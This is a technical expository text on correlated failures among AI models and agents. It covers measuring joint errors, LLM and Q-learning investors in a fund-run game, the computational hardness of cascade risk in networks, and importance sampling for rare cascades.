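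A risk estimate requires knowing how often models are wrong at the same time, which agreement among wrong answers does not measure. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. Up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms. In the simulation, the share was about 20%. But some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom all 20 firms correctly rejected, so the 20% may include cases that were not joint failures.

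*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation between three language models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

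Since the questions dated back as far as 2019, the models could have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Removing them left 414 questions and barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter misses outcomes that only one or two of the models had learned.

A more serious problem is that all three errors are measured against the same outcome, so they would correlate even if the forecasters had no flaw in common. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening, and each forecaster estimates that chance correctly apart from independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome then adds a variance of 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 to every error and the noise adds only 0.01, so the errors correlate at 0.21/0.22 = 0.95. Spiro contrasts the models with human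 forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier literature. A fair comparison would need human errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way.

### Hard questions or shared flaws

Models may err together only because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose 20% of questions are hard, and each of two models gets 60% of the hard questions and 10% of the others wrong. Each model is wrong on 20% of questions overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of question, both are wrong on

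0.2 · 0.6² + 0.8 · 0.1² = 8% of questions,

which is twice the 0.2² = 4% that the overall error rates suggest. The general formula, which Ghanem takes from the software-reliability researchers Eckhardt and Lee, is

P(both fail on x) = E[b(x)] · E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x)),

where b(x) and t(x) are the two systems' failure probabilities on input x. The covariance is positive whenever the inputs that are harder for one system are also harder for the other.

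Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for difficulty using data from the same two leaderboards. They borrowed a model from educational testing in which the probability that model j answers item i correctly is

Φ(a_i · θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is higher for easier items, a_i determines how much ability matters, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated the remainders between models. Most pairs of models showed strong positive correlations when the difficulty term d_i was left out. Including it shrank the correlations substantially and made some slightly negative.

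This result does not rule out a shared flaw, because the difficulty estimates come from the models themselves. If a flaw makes all the models fail on the same questions, those questions look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 random forests (models built from many decision trees) that predicted people's incomes. When they analysed the forests alone, the method attributed the excess correlation to difficulty. The correlation reappeared when they added other types of model that made different mistakes. OpenAI's models on HELM showed the same pattern. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether the HELM models lack a common flaw or are so alike that the method cannot detect one.

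More data on which models are right or wrong together would not show whether a real shared component causes their joint failures. Jo and colleagues prove that any joint distribution of right and wrong answers can be written as a mixture of independent ones. The hidden variable that selects among them can be the list of which models are wrong. Given that list, each model is wrong with probability 0 or 1, so the errors are independent. A hidden variable that explains the joint failures therefore always exists, but it need not correspond to a real component.

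If all agents receive the same input, the probability that many fail together does not depend on whether the fault lies in the input or in the models. The cause matters when agents work on different tasks, because a hard question then affects only the agent that receives it, while a failed shared component still affects every agent that needs it. Benchmarks give every model the same questions, so correlations measured on them may overstate the risk from hard questions, and they do not measure the risk from outages. The remedy also depends on the cause, since replacing a model does not clarify an ambiguous specification.

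To identify a shared flaw, researchers have to vary what the systems share. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), of the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, trained models with known overlaps. In one test, eight models predicted Californian house prices from the same data, each omitting a different input variable, and their errors showed moderate to strong correlations. But all eight predicted prices for the same houses, so unusual houses could account for part of the correlation. For models built on one foundation model, Li and colleagues used different tasks and correlated the average errors. This avoids shared test cases, but average errors can show only whether a weaker foundation model yields weaker models, not whether those models would fail at the same time.

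Ghanem proposes a test for a model that reviews code written by another model. The tester would divide the rate at which the reviewer misses flaws the writing model introduced by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. A ratio above 1 would indicate correlated failure, provided the two sets of flaws were equally hard to find.

An operator may still want to know in advance which models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their texts compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

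[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 180 together have a distance of (180 − 100)/120, or 0.67. If they shared more patterns, the joint file would be shorter and the distance smaller. Tieman and Markou calculated this distance for 50 answers by each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They also shuffled the bytes of each answer and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled texts could explain, leaving only differences in the order of the text.

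They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs whose texts differed more had less overlap in their failures, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The chance-corrected overlap fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts to 0.086 for the pairs with the most different texts. It barely changed across the range of differences in meaning, moving only from 0.141 to 0.139.

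The correction for chance adjusts for wrong answers that most models tend to choose, but it does not fully adjust for hard questions because it calculates the expected rate of joint errors from each model's overall error rate. The relationship is also weak, with a correlation of −0.22 that explains only about 5% of the variation in ranks. It also depends on the shuffling correction, since the uncorrected distance was mildly associated with more shared failure. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing models that are far apart makes a system more reliable.

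### One decision rule and one language model

Agents with no faulty component can still cause damage together if they react to a situation in the same way. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper that does not represent the bank's views, gave the same decision to two kinds of AI investor. Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them choose at the same time whether to withdraw their money. Withdrawing pays 1. If W investors withdraw, staying pays

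2θ · (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. The factor 1.25 reflects the loss the fund takes when it sells assets in a hurry. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 do. Below θ = 0.5 it is always better to withdraw, and above about 0.77 always better to stay. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

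The first group were Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error to estimate what each action pays. After 500,000 practice rounds, all 30 agents withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. For the other group, Anand and colleagues sent the same prompt to DeepSeek's R1 model once for each of the 30 investors, with the randomness setting at zero. In the middle range, these investors split, with some expecting the others to stay and some preparing for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between the calls apparently led the model to reason differently.

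Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default, so that the fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff stayed the same, and the language-model investors behaved almost as before. But the Q-learning agents now withdrew in large numbers, even at values of θ where staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

Their learning rule explains the difference. After each round, an agent's new estimate for the action it took is 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the latest payoff. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Five defaults in a row cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The probability of five in a row is only 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, but there are many chances for it to happen during long training. The agent then prefers to withdraw, and because it experiments less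 as training goes on, it may never discover its mistake. Anand and colleagues found that slower learning delayed the mass withdrawals without removing their cause, and that mass withdrawals were less common when defaults caused smaller losses.

In the middle range, the language-model investors acted less alike than the separately trained Q-learning agents, even though they all had the same model and prompt. Judging by shared components alone would therefore have given the wrong answer about which group acted more alike. How alike agents act affects the risk of mass withdrawal. If 30 agents each withdraw with probability 50% and decide independently, about 15 withdraw, give or take 3. If they all follow one rule whose output is "withdraw" half the time, either all 30 withdraw or none do.

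The degree of dependence within a group also changes with conditions. The same language-model investors split when the fund's strength was in the middle range, all withdrew when it was weak, and all stayed when it was strong, so a correlation measured in one range would be wrong in another. These results come from a single language model in a stylised game, with only three repetitions of each setting, so they do not show that language models in general would avoid a run on a fund.

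When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of investing from the prompt and kept only the payoffs, fewer language-model investors withdrew. A prompt used by many agents is therefore also a shared component, and an operator who edits it can change the behaviour of all of them at once.

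## Why expected and worst-case losses are hard to compute

Even if an analyst knows every dependency in a network and the correct probability for each, computing the exact expected loss, or finding the worst cascade that a limited trigger could start, may take longer than any computer could run. The evidence for this comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

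An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether any 20 of 100 shared components could bring down 500 agents by failing together. A computer can check a given set of 20 by simulating its failure, but there are 5.4 × 10²⁰ such sets to search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

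In *Complexity of counting*, Arora and Barak (2006) define #P (pronounced "sharp P"), a class of problems where the task is to count solutions rather than decide whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in #P in polynomial time. Such an algorithm would also make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, because counting a problem's solutions shows whether it has any. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

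### Counting the routes of a failure

Suppose a network has four agents, A to D, where B reads from A, C reads from A and B, and D reads from B and C. Each of these five links passes on a failure with probability 1/2. In the independent-cascade model, a newly failed agent has one chance to bring down each agent that reads from it. We can therefore toss a coin for each link in advance to decide whether it is open or closed. If A fails, the cascade consists of A and every agent it can reach through open links.

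The five links give 2⁵ = 32 equally likely cases. A fails in all of them, B in 16, C in 20 and D in 15, so the expected number of failures is 83/32, or about 2.6.

Quicker calculations give wrong answers because the routes overlap. Three routes lead from A to D: through B, through C, and through B and then C. Their probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 5/8. This sum is higher than the true probability that D fails, 15/32, because it counts a case once for every open route. The adoption model of Xie and colleagues instead treats an agent's sources as independent, which here gives 31/64, only slightly too high.

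The same shortcut can be badly wrong. Suppose D reads ten agents that fail exactly when agent M fails. M fails with probability 10%, and each of the ten passes its failure to D with probability 1/2. D then fails with probability just under 10%, but treating the ten as independent gives 40%.

Listing every case avoids these errors, but each additional link doubles the number of cases:

| Network | Links | Cases |
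|---|---|---|
| The four agents above | 5 | 32 |
| Four agents, all read all | 12 | 4,096 |
| Ten agents, all read all | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| A hundred agents, each reads three others | 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A cleverer method might avoid listing every case, but probably not for every network. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems*, proved that many natural counting problems are #P-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems in the class #P. One of them is network reliability, the probability that a working route connects two given points. If each link works independently with probability 1/2, this probability is the number of cases with a working route divided by the number of all cases, so computing it amounts to counting. An analyst can quickly check whether a failure at A could reach D, but computing how likely that is may take exponentially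 long.

Expected spread is at least as hard to compute as reliability. Adding a fifth agent, E, that fails whenever D does raises the expected number of failures from 83/32 to 98/32. The increase, 15/32, is the probability that D fails. Running a fast exact method for expected spread with and without E would therefore solve the reliability problem, so computing expected spread in the independent-cascade model is #P-hard. *Scalable influence maximization in social networks under the linear threshold model* (Chen, Yuan and Zhang, 2010) proves the same for a model in which an agent fails once the combined weight of its failed sources reaches a randomly drawn threshold.

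Computing reliability remains #P-complete even in networks without feedback loops, as Provan notes. It is easy in a tree, where only one route leads from the trigger to each agent, so the analyst can multiply the probabilities along it. *Computing Network Reliability in Time Polynomial in the Number of Cuts* gives an exact algorithm that is fast when the network has few cuts, which are sets of links whose removal separates the trigger from the agent. A chain of n links has only n minimal cuts, but in densely connected networks the number can grow exponentially.

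### The worst shock of a given size

Regulators often want to know the worst that could happen if a limited amount of value disappeared. Klages-Mundt and Minca (2021), in *Optimal Intervention in Economic Networks using Influence Maximization Methods*, study this question in a model by the economists Elliott, Golub and Jackson. Firms own shares in assets and in one another, and a firm whose value falls below a threshold suffers an extra loss. The firms' book values V satisfy

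V = CV + Dp − (failure costs).

Here p lists the asset prices, D_ik is the share of asset k that firm i owns, and C_ij is the share of firm j that firm i owns. If firm i has failed, the model subtracts its failure cost β_i. Book values count an asset more than once when firms own each other, so the model multiplies each firm's book value by the fraction of the firm that belongs to owners outside the network to get its market value. Firm i fails if its market value is below its threshold θ_i.

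Suppose firm 1 owns an asset worth 10, and firm 2 owns 40% of firm 1 and a separate asset worth 10. Their book values are 10 and 14, and their market values are 6 and 14. Firm 1 fails if its market value drops below 5.5, and it then loses another 5. Firm 2 fails if its market value drops below 12. If firm 1's asset falls from 10 to 9, the firm's market value drops to 5.4 and it fails, which reduces its book value to 4. Firm 2's stake is now worth 1.6 instead of 4, so firm 2's value drops to 11.6 and it fails too. Without the failure cost, firm 2 would have been worth 13.6 and survived.

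When the new asset prices are known, a computer can follow the cascade in polynomial time. Klages-Mundt and Minca prove that determining whether a given fraction of the firms could fail is NP-hard when the analyst knows how much value might disappear in total but not from which assets. This holds even if the analyst knows every holding, threshold and failure cost.

Their proof starts from the independent-set problem, which is known to be NP-hard. It asks whether a graph has k nodes of which no two are neighbours. The proof turns any such graph into a network of assets and firms, so that a fast method for finding the worst shock would also solve the independent-set problem:

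- Each node of the graph becomes an asset.
- Each pair of neighbouring nodes becomes one firm, which fails if either of the two assets loses its value.
- Each pair of nodes that are not neighbours becomes two firms, each of which depends on just one of the two assets.

In a graph with n nodes, each asset then affects n − 1 firms, and two assets have a firm in common only if their nodes are neighbours. Prices can only be 0 or 1, so a shock of size k wipes out k assets. The number of firms that fail is

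k(n − 1) − (number of neighbouring pairs among the k nodes).

Wiping out k assets brings down k(n − 1) firms only if the corresponding k nodes form an independent set. For example, four nodes in a row, 1–2–3–4, produce nine firms. Wiping out assets 1 and 3 brings down six of them, but wiping out 1 and 2 brings down only five, because those two assets share a firm.

These networks contain no cascades, because Klages-Mundt and Minca set all cross-holdings and failure costs to zero, so no firm's failure affects another. The problem is hard because the initial failures can combine in so many ways. It is just as hard for AI agents that depend on shared models and data sources, since the proof still holds if "asset" is replaced with "component" and "firm" with "agent".

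### How good an approximation can be

Klages-Mundt and Minca state that the maximum damage from a shock is also hard to approximate to within a constant factor, but their reduction does not establish this for every constant. In the networks the reduction uses, each asset brings down a fixed set of firms. A classic result on covering problems guarantees that picking assets one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new failures, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum.

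Approximation becomes much harder when firms can survive one loss but not several. Hemenway and Khanna (2018), in *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, use the same model with two groups of banks. Banks on the left own one asset each, and banks on the right own small stakes in some of the banks on the left. The shock is just large enough to make K banks on the left fail, and a bank on the right fails only if it holds stakes in all of them. To bring down K banks on the right as well, the shock has to hit a group of K banks on the left that have K shareholders in common. Finding the largest such group is NP-hard.

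Hemenway and Khanna then attach a chain of further banks to each bank on the right, so the whole chain fails when that bank does. With K = 100 and chains of 98 banks, the worst shock causes 10,000 failures if a complete group of 100 by 100 exists. If the largest group is only 10 by 10, it causes at most 1,090. If another well-studied problem is as hard as assumed, no polynomial-time method can estimate the maximum to within any constant factor on all such networks. Picking banks one at a time gives little guidance here, because the first 99 may bring down no banks on the right.

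*On the Computational Complexity of Measuring Global Stability of Banking Networks* (Berman, DasGupta and colleagues, 2018) reaches similar conclusions with a different model. In this model, banks lend to one another, and a shock removes part of the outside assets of selected banks. A bank whose losses exceed its equity fails and passes the excess to its lenders. Even if the lending network has no loops, no polynomial-time method for choosing which banks to shock can guarantee more than 63% of the maximum number of failures, unless P = NP. The limits are stricter when banks differ in size.

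In this model, a larger trigger can do less damage. In one network, bank c has lent to banks a and b, and banks d and e have lent to c. If the shock hits only a and b, both fail and pass a combined loss of 1.2 to c. That exceeds c's equity of 0.3, so c fails and passes 0.45 each to d and e, which also fail. If the shock hits all five banks, c fails immediately with an excess loss of only 0.1. The losses from a and b reach c after it has failed and go no further, so d and e survive. This result depends on the model's rule that a failed bank passes on no later losses, but it shows that testing only the largest triggers may miss the worst outcome.

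Some networks are hard to evaluate even if the analyst knows where the shock hits. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, add credit default swaps, which pay out when a third bank fails, to a model of debts between banks. With ordinary debts alone, a computer can work out in polynomial time how much each bank can pay. With the swaps, a consistent set of payments may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from having to settle all payments at once, which a simulation that follows AI agents step by step does not have to do.

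A small mistake about one dependency can matter far more in a network with strong feedback loops, so an analyst needs to know the links more precisely. Loops do not cause the hardness in Hemenway and Khanna's proof, but another of their examples shows this effect. Two banks own about 95% of each other, so their book values include the same asset many times over, and one bank's book value is nearly ten times what the asset is worth. If the analyst credits a 0.5% stake in that bank to the wrong owner, this misallocates about 5% of the total asset value. Without loops, the error could be no more than 0.5%.

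### From the worst case to the expected value

Klages-Mundt and Minca also argue that expected values are NP-hard to compute. In their model, each asset independently loses its value with probability 1 − q. All the assets in a particular set of b therefore fail with probability (1 − q)^b, which they call "non-vanishing" as the network grows. Since it is NP-hard to determine whether a shock of that size can cause a large cascade, they conclude that it is also NP-hard to determine whether the expected value is above a given level.

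This step does not work for the networks in their own proof, where no firm depends on more than two assets. In the example with nine firms, three depend on two assets and six depend on one. If each asset fails with probability 1%, the expected number of failures is

6 · 0.01 + 3 · (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.12.

The same short calculation gives the expected loss for any graph, even when the worst shock is hard to find. This is because the total expected loss is the sum of each firm's expected loss, while the worst-case loss depends on which firms fail together.

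The expected loss is hard to compute only if losses depend on many assets at once. Even then, (1 − q)^b stays above a fixed level only if b, the number of assets a shock hits, does not grow with the network. If b is fixed, the analyst can list all the shocks. A network of m assets has at most m^b sets of size b, which is polynomial in m, and following each shock through the network also takes polynomial time. With 100 assets, for example, there are 161,700 shocks that hit exactly three.

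The NP-hard cases therefore require b to grow, and the probability of each shock then shrinks exponentially. If each of 100 assets fails independently with probability 1%, a particular set of 20 fails with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, so its failure would have to cost 10⁴⁰ dollars to add one dollar to the expected loss. The probability that any 20 or more fail is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰. Even if every such shock destroyed a network of 2,000 firms, these shocks would add only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ to the expected number of firm failures.

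Klages-Mundt and Minca point out that losses from failures could be arbitrarily large, and a hardness proof may use such losses, but real losses have limits. Exact expected losses are still hard to compute because routes overlap in the reliability problem, but a single disastrous and extremely improbable shock is not a practical reason to give up on estimating them.

### Absolute and relative accuracy

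A problem can be #P-hard to solve exactly and still easy to approximate. Arora and Barak's example is counting the ways to pair up the members of two groups when only certain pairs are allowed. Computing the exact count is #P-complete, but a randomised algorithm can come within a few percent of it in polynomial time. For other counting problems, even approximating the count to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

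Plain simulation offers a weaker guarantee that applies to any network one can simulate. Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and a maximum M. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent runs is within a·M of the true expected loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2a²).

With 95% confidence, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the expected loss to within 1% of M, regardless of how many agents there are or how they are connected. In the network of a hundred agents with 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, that many runs give the expected number of failures to within one agent.

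This error is absolute, measured against the largest possible loss M, so the guarantee may be useless if the expected loss is small compared with M. Suppose a hundred agents together cause ordinary losses of about $1,000 a day, and on 1 day in 10,000 a large cascade costs $100 million. The cascade adds $10,000 to the expected daily loss, bringing it to $11,000. An error of 1% of the maximum loss is $1 million, so the guarantee is almost useless to the operator. Estimating the cascade's contribution to within 10% takes about a million runs, by the formula used for tail probabilities.

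No fast method can guarantee a small relative error for every network unless it also solves NP-hard problems. The same networks of assets and firms show why. Suppose the graph has 100 nodes, each asset fails independently with probability 10⁻²³, and we want the probability that at least 20 · 99 = 1,980 firms fail. If some set of 20 assets can bring down that many firms, the probability is at least about 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. If not, at least 21 assets have to fail, and the probability is at most about a fiftieth of 10⁻⁴⁶⁰. A method that was always accurate to within a factor of two could distinguish these cases and so determine whether the graph has an independent set of 20 nodes.

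At the probabilities that matter in practice, which are far larger than 10⁻⁴⁶⁰, the obstacle is the number of runs that plain simulation needs. That number depends on how rare the event is, not on the shape of the network. The hardness result shows that no general method can entirely remove this dependence on rarity, so faster methods have to use features of the particular network.

### Hard networks and ordinary ones

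A hardness proof shows only that some networks are difficult, and researchers construct those networks for the proof. Real networks may have a simpler structure. In the model of Berman and colleagues, finding the worst shock to n banks takes only about n³ steps if the lending links form a tree that leads to a single bank and every bank fails when the shock hits it. Finding the shock that most harms one particular bank is NP-hard in general but can be done efficiently on trees (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2021, *Debt Swapping for Risk Mitigation in Financial Networks*). AI agents that share a few base models and data sources are unlikely to form a tree, because many routes meet at those components.

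Approximate methods can also help with problems that are hard in theory. Klages-Mundt and Minca built a model of the world economy with up to 2,464 sectors and simulated 5,000 shocks. After each shock, they used a quick rule of thumb to choose which sectors to support, with a budget of 1% of initial asset value. This support reduced the average number of failures by 42%, and the average in the worst tenth of outcomes by 23%. They call this a proof of concept because they had to assume the thresholds, failure costs and shocks. They did not compare the rule's choices with the best possible ones, so the results don't show how close the rule comes to the optimum.

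Berman and colleagues also describe a later study, by two of them, of more than 700,000 combinations of network types and parameters. Stability changed abruptly in certain parameter ranges, so an estimate for one network may not hold for a slightly different one. Correlated initial failures also did more damage than random ones.

Correlation also undermines the argument that a dangerous set of failures is too improbable to matter. The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ for a set of 20 assumes independence, and a hidden shared component like the one among the hundred agents would make it far too low. Hemenway and Khanna note that an analyst can usually estimate the number of failures under a given probability model of asset prices, but the true number may be very different if the model is wrong, for example because prices do not move independently. Analysts who doubt independence therefore have to know which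 sets of components would be ruinous if they failed together, and finding the worst of those sets is NP-hard.

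## Simulating rare cascades with importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling and splitting both avoid most of the wasted runs of plain simulation. Importance sampling simulates an altered model and corrects for the alteration. Splitting keeps the original probabilities and copies the runs that get part of the way to a large cascade. With either method, thousands of runs can give an estimate as accurate as trillions of plain runs would, but the estimate can also be far too low even when its reported error is small.

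### Weights that undo the alteration

Write f(x) for the probability of a complete run x under the original model and g(x) for its probability under the altered one. Let A be the set of runs with a large cascade. The probability of a large cascade is then

p = Σ f(x) = Σ [f(x)/g(x)] · g(x), summed over all runs x in A.

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from g, in which each run in A counts as its likelihood ratio, or weight, w(x) = f(x)/g(x), and any other run counts as zero. If the alteration makes a run in A a thousand times more likely, that run counts for a thousandth. To estimate p, the analyst draws n runs from g, adds up the weights of those with a large cascade and divides by n. The result equals p on average, provided g gives every possible run in A some probability. If the analyst multiplies each weight by the run's loss before adding, the result estimates the expected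 loss from large cascades.

Tong and Stadler (2022), in *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions*, give the variance of this estimate:

(1/n) · (M − p²), where M is the average under g of w(x)², counting runs outside A as zero.

The variance would be zero if every run fell in A and had the same weight. This happens if g(x) = f(x)/p for runs in A and zero for all others, because every weight is then p. Nobody can use this distribution directly, since its formula contains the unknown p, but the altered simulation should approximate it by making large cascades common and their weights nearly equal.

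Take the hundred independent agents again, each of which fails on 1% of days, so that at least 10 fail together with probability 7.6 × 10⁻⁸. If the simulation uses a failure rate r instead of 1%, a run with k failures has the weight

(0.01/r)^k · (0.99/(1 − r))^(100 − k).

The binomial distribution then gives the exact number of runs needed:

| Failure rate in the simulation | Runs for 10% relative error |
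|---|---|
| 1% (plain simulation) | 1.3 billion |
| 5% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 540 |
| 20% | 25,000 |
| 30% | 72 million |

A rate of 10% works well because a typical run then has about 10 failures, and 92% of the real large events have exactly 10. At 30%, a typical run has 30 failures, and only about one run in a million has exactly 10.

### A cascade of at least 100 failures

The same method works for the branching process, in which each failure directly causes a Poisson number of further failures with mean m. At m = 0.5, the chance of at least 100 failures in total is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Plain simulation would need 5.7 trillion runs to estimate it to within 10%.

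Suppose the analyst simulates at a branching mean of 1 instead. A failure that directly causes k others has probability e^(−m)·m^k/k! under the original model and e^(−1)/k! under the altered one, so it contributes a factor of e^(1−m)·m^k to the weight. A run with n failures has n such factors. The values of k add up to n − 1, because every failure except the first has a direct cause within the run. The weight of the whole run is therefore

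w = e^((1−m)n) · m^(n−1) = (m·e^(1−m))^n / m.

At m = 0.5 this is 2 · 0.824^n, or about 8 × 10⁻⁹ for a run with 100 failures.

The runs also need a stopping rule, because the expected number of failures per run is infinite at a branching mean of 1. A simple rule is to stop a run once it reaches 200 failures and count it as zero. This leaves out cascades of 200 or more failures, but at m = 0.5 they make up only about 1.5 in a billion of the cascades with at least 100 failures.

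With this rule, M is about 267p², so the squared relative error is about 266/n, and 27,000 runs give a relative error of 10%. The average run has about 22 failures, which makes about 600,000 simulated failures in total, compared with more than 11 trillion for plain simulation.

The mean that needs the fewest runs does not always need the least computation. Simulating at a mean of 0.9 takes 41,000 runs, but they average only 10 failures each, which reduces the total to about 410,000 simulated failures. A mean of 2 makes the method useless because most runs exceed 200 failures and nearly all the others die out early. The chance that a run ends with 100 to 199 failures is about 3 in 10¹⁷, so in practice every run counts as zero.

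An analyst can reuse the runs to test other values of m, because only the weight formula changes. For m = 0.6, the 27,000 runs at mean 1 give a probability of about 8.7 × 10⁻⁸, again to within about 10%. That is 5,000 times the probability at m = 0.5. An analyst who knows the branching mean only to within 0.1 therefore gains little from reducing the simulation error below 10%.

### Altering a network stage by stage

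In a real network, each failure changes the probabilities of the next ones. *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2016) therefore alters the failure probabilities at each stage of a simulated blackout. The state of the grid after each stage determines the probability p that a given component fails in the next. The method multiplies p by a factor η, subject to an upper limit, to get the altered probability q. The weight of the run is the product, over all components and stages, of p/q for each component that fails and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for each that survives. With η = 2, twenty outages reduce the weight by a factor of about a million.

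The method was tested on a standard model grid with 300 nodes and a total load of 24,000 megawatts. For blackouts of less than 1,000 megawatts, 2,000 weighted runs gave nearly the same probabilities as 50,000 plain runs. The weighted runs also produced blackouts of up to 1,400 megawatts, with an estimated probability near 10⁻⁸. With η = 2, they produced blackouts of more than 2,000 megawatts, with an estimated probability near 10⁻¹⁶. The plain runs contained no blackouts above 1,000 megawatts, so they cannot confirm these two estimates.

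A larger η worsens the estimates for small blackouts. With η = 2, the variance for blackouts below 600 megawatts was higher than in plain simulation. On a real 1,122-node provincial grid in China, weighting raised the variance for blackouts of at least 1,000 megawatts from 5.6 to 7.8, in the same units. At 3,000 megawatts, weighting reduced the variance to a twentieth.

Guo and colleagues argue that any η above 1 should help, but their argument treats the factors for surviving components as roughly 1. This approximation can fail in a large network. Suppose each of the Chinese grid's 1,792 lines and transformers has a failure probability of 0.1% per stage, and η = 2. Each survivor then contributes a factor of only 1.001, but together they contribute a factor of about 6 per stage. A stage with one outage has a weight of about 3, so it is about a third as likely in the altered simulation as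 in the original. The alteration therefore makes fast cascades easier to find but slow ones, with one outage at a time, harder to find.

### Letting the simulation choose the alteration

The cross-entropy method chooses the altered distribution from earlier runs. The analyst picks a family of distributions, such as all possible failure rates r, and looks for the member closest to the ideal one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the ideal distribution and the candidate. For the hundred agents, the best r is the average share of agents that fail in a large event:

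r = E[L | L ≥ 10] / 100 = 10.1%.

This rate is close to the best in the table. The analyst can estimate it without having seen any large event by raising the simulated rate in steps. At least 3 agents fail in roughly the worst tenth of the original runs, and these runs average 3.3 failures. When the analyst simulates at 3.3%, roughly a tenth of the runs have at least 6 failures, and their weighted average is 6.1. At 6.1%, nearly a tenth of the runs have at least 10 failures, and the analyst uses these to estimate the final rate.

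Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) use a version of this in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* to find line faults that overload other parts of a power grid. Their model grid has 177 lines, and the simulation draws which line has the fault and how long it lasts. In each of 15 rounds, they simulate 200 faults, keep the 20 that cause the longest overloads, and shift the distribution towards those. They then fix the distribution and draw new faults for the final estimate.

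Each round keeps 90% of every line's old probability, so even a line that never appears among the worst 20 keeps at least a fifth of its original probability. This reduces the risk of losing a whole type of failure early on. Almada and colleagues' weighted simulations ran about 4 to 7 times faster than plain simulation at the numbers of runs they chose, but they say they did not show that the two methods were equally precise.

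Fitting the altered distribution takes more runs as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Tong and Stadler therefore begin with large deviation theory, which studies the most likely way for a very unlikely event to happen. They search for the most probable combination of inputs that causes a failure, then fit the distribution only in the few directions that matter most near that point. They assume there is a single most probable point, so if a network can fail in two quite different ways, a distribution centred on one may miss the other.

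Blanchet, Li and Nakayama (2018), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Distribution Networks*, apply the theory to networks that share excess load, such as power grids and web servers. Each node has a fixed supply and a random demand, and passes any excess demand to its neighbours. The network fails if the total excess is above a threshold. Blanchet and colleagues prove that when supplies are large, the most likely cause of failure is that demand exceeds supply at a single node, the one where supply is smallest relative to the standard deviation of demand. Their simulation therefore forces at least one node into overload in every run. It picks this node with probability proportional to its chance of overload, so some runs start from less likely nodes.

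### Starting every run with a trigger

Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, study the same kind of simulation in a more general form. Suppose an analyst has a list of J rare events with known probabilities P₁ to P_J and wants the probability that at least one of them happens. Adding up the P_j gives an upper limit, B, but it counts a case twice if two of the events happen together. The method corrects for this as follows:

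1. Pick one event with probability P_j/B.
2. Simulate the system given that this event happens.
3. Count how many of the J events happen in the run, and call the number S.
4. Average B/S over all runs.

A run with S events could have started from any of them, so it is S times as likely to be sampled. Dividing its weight by S corrects for this. The weights vary by at most a factor of J.

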